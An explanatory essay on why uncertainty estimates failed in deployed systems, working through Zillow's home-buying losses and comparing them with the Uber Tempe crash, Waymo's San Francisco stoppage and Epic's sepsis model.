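Zillow, a US property website, launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes, repair them and resell them. It announced in November 2021 that it would close the programme. It wrote down about $304 million in its third-quarter results because it had paid more for homes than it then expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company had anticipated.

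Zillow explained that forecasting played a role in its losses, but not how much each cause contributed. Either of two sources of uncertainty could lead to a loss even with a fairly accurate valuation model. The calculations below illustrate how this could happen and are not estimates of what happened at Zillow.

The first source is owners' choice of whether to sell. Suppose a company's offers are right on average across all the homes it values, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value. The company then overpays by an average of $16,000 on the homes it buys.

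Overall coverage would not reveal this bias. A 90% interval of about $33,000 either side of the valuation contains the true value of 90% of all homes, and also of 90% of the homes whose owners accept. But among accepted offers, every error is in the same direction. Engineers could detect the bias by measuring the average signed error on homes the company bought. The effect would be weaker with real owners, who don't know their homes' exact value, but they may know about a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that isn't in the model's data.

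The second source of uncertainty is a change in the whole market between purchase and resale. If the forecast errors for 1,000 homes are independent, each with a standard deviation of $20,000, they mostly cancel out, and the total error has a standard deviation of about $630,000. But if the market ends up $20,000 per home below the forecast, the company loses $20 million. If the model reports the same uncertainty for each home in both cases, the company can't tell a manageable risk from a very large one.

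To estimate the second risk, engineers should treat each quarter as one case, because homes sold in the same quarter share a market. Zillow had about 14 quarters of purchases by the end of September 2021. Split conformal prediction needs at least 19 independent cases for a finite margin at 95% coverage, so thousands of sales spread over 14 quarters couldn't have provided one. Those quarters also included a pandemic, which makes it doubtful that they were exchangeable.

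Adaptive methods would have helped only to a limited extent, because the company couldn't know its final error on a home until the home sold, often months later. By then it could have bought many more. A wider interval could inform later purchases but couldn't undo those already made. The company could have limited this risk by buying fewer homes until it had resold earlier ones.

### Estimates, design and incentives

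The table applies the four questions to each case. The last two rows are inferences, because none of the accounts reports a test of these estimators.

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Epic, version 1 | Zillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varied? | The pedestrian's route and the labels for her | Traffic signals, and the number of cars asking for help | Hospitals, definitions of sepsis and the timing of treatment | Home prices and probably which owners sold |
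| Did the model represent it? | It had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | It represented each signal, but apparently not the shared cause | It used treatment as an input | Not well enough to set safe prices |
| Did the estimate move? | The labels did, but the collision forecast came too late | Yes, many cars asked for help | Often after doctors had acted | Yes, after the company had bought the homes |
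| Could anyone act on it? | The software delayed braking, and the operator was looking away | Remote staff could, but too slowly | Doctors could, but many alerts were false or late | The company could stop buying, but not undo purchases |
| What could have shown the gap? | Coverage for objects that had changed class | The variance of requests across the fleet | Local tests on predictions made before treatment | Signed errors on purchased homes, and tests on whole quarters |
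| What would have missed it? | Overall coverage, or an ensemble with the same goals | Calibration of individual cars | An ensemble with the same inputs and labels | Coverage across all valuations |

Poor estimates were the main cause of the failure in the Epic case. The first version ranked patients badly at several hospitals, and a better model improved the results without any change to the alert procedure. Hospitals' decisions also contributed. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally, according to a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, three years after Epic had released the second.

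Design and oversight explain more of the Tempe crash. Uber had accepted that its experimental software would make mistakes, but it had removed or weakened the protections against them. The company told investigators that switching from two operators per vehicle to one let it put more test vehicles on the road. This shows that an operational goal influenced how many people were watching the road, though it doesn't prove that Uber knowingly traded safety for speed.

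The San Francisco failure was mainly due to fleet-level design. Better uncertainty estimates could have reduced unnecessary requests, but even perfectly calibrated estimates could have been high for every car at the same time. Waymo had reason to keep as many cars as possible in service, while some of the disruption when those cars stopped fell on other road users. Nothing in the company's account shows that this incentive delayed its decision to pause.

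Zillow's losses came from both its forecasting errors and the scale of its purchases. A small programme with the same errors would have lost much less. The company said that continuing to expand would have made its earnings and balance sheet too volatile. A better-calibrated prediction interval would have reduced the losses only if managers had responded by buying fewer homes.
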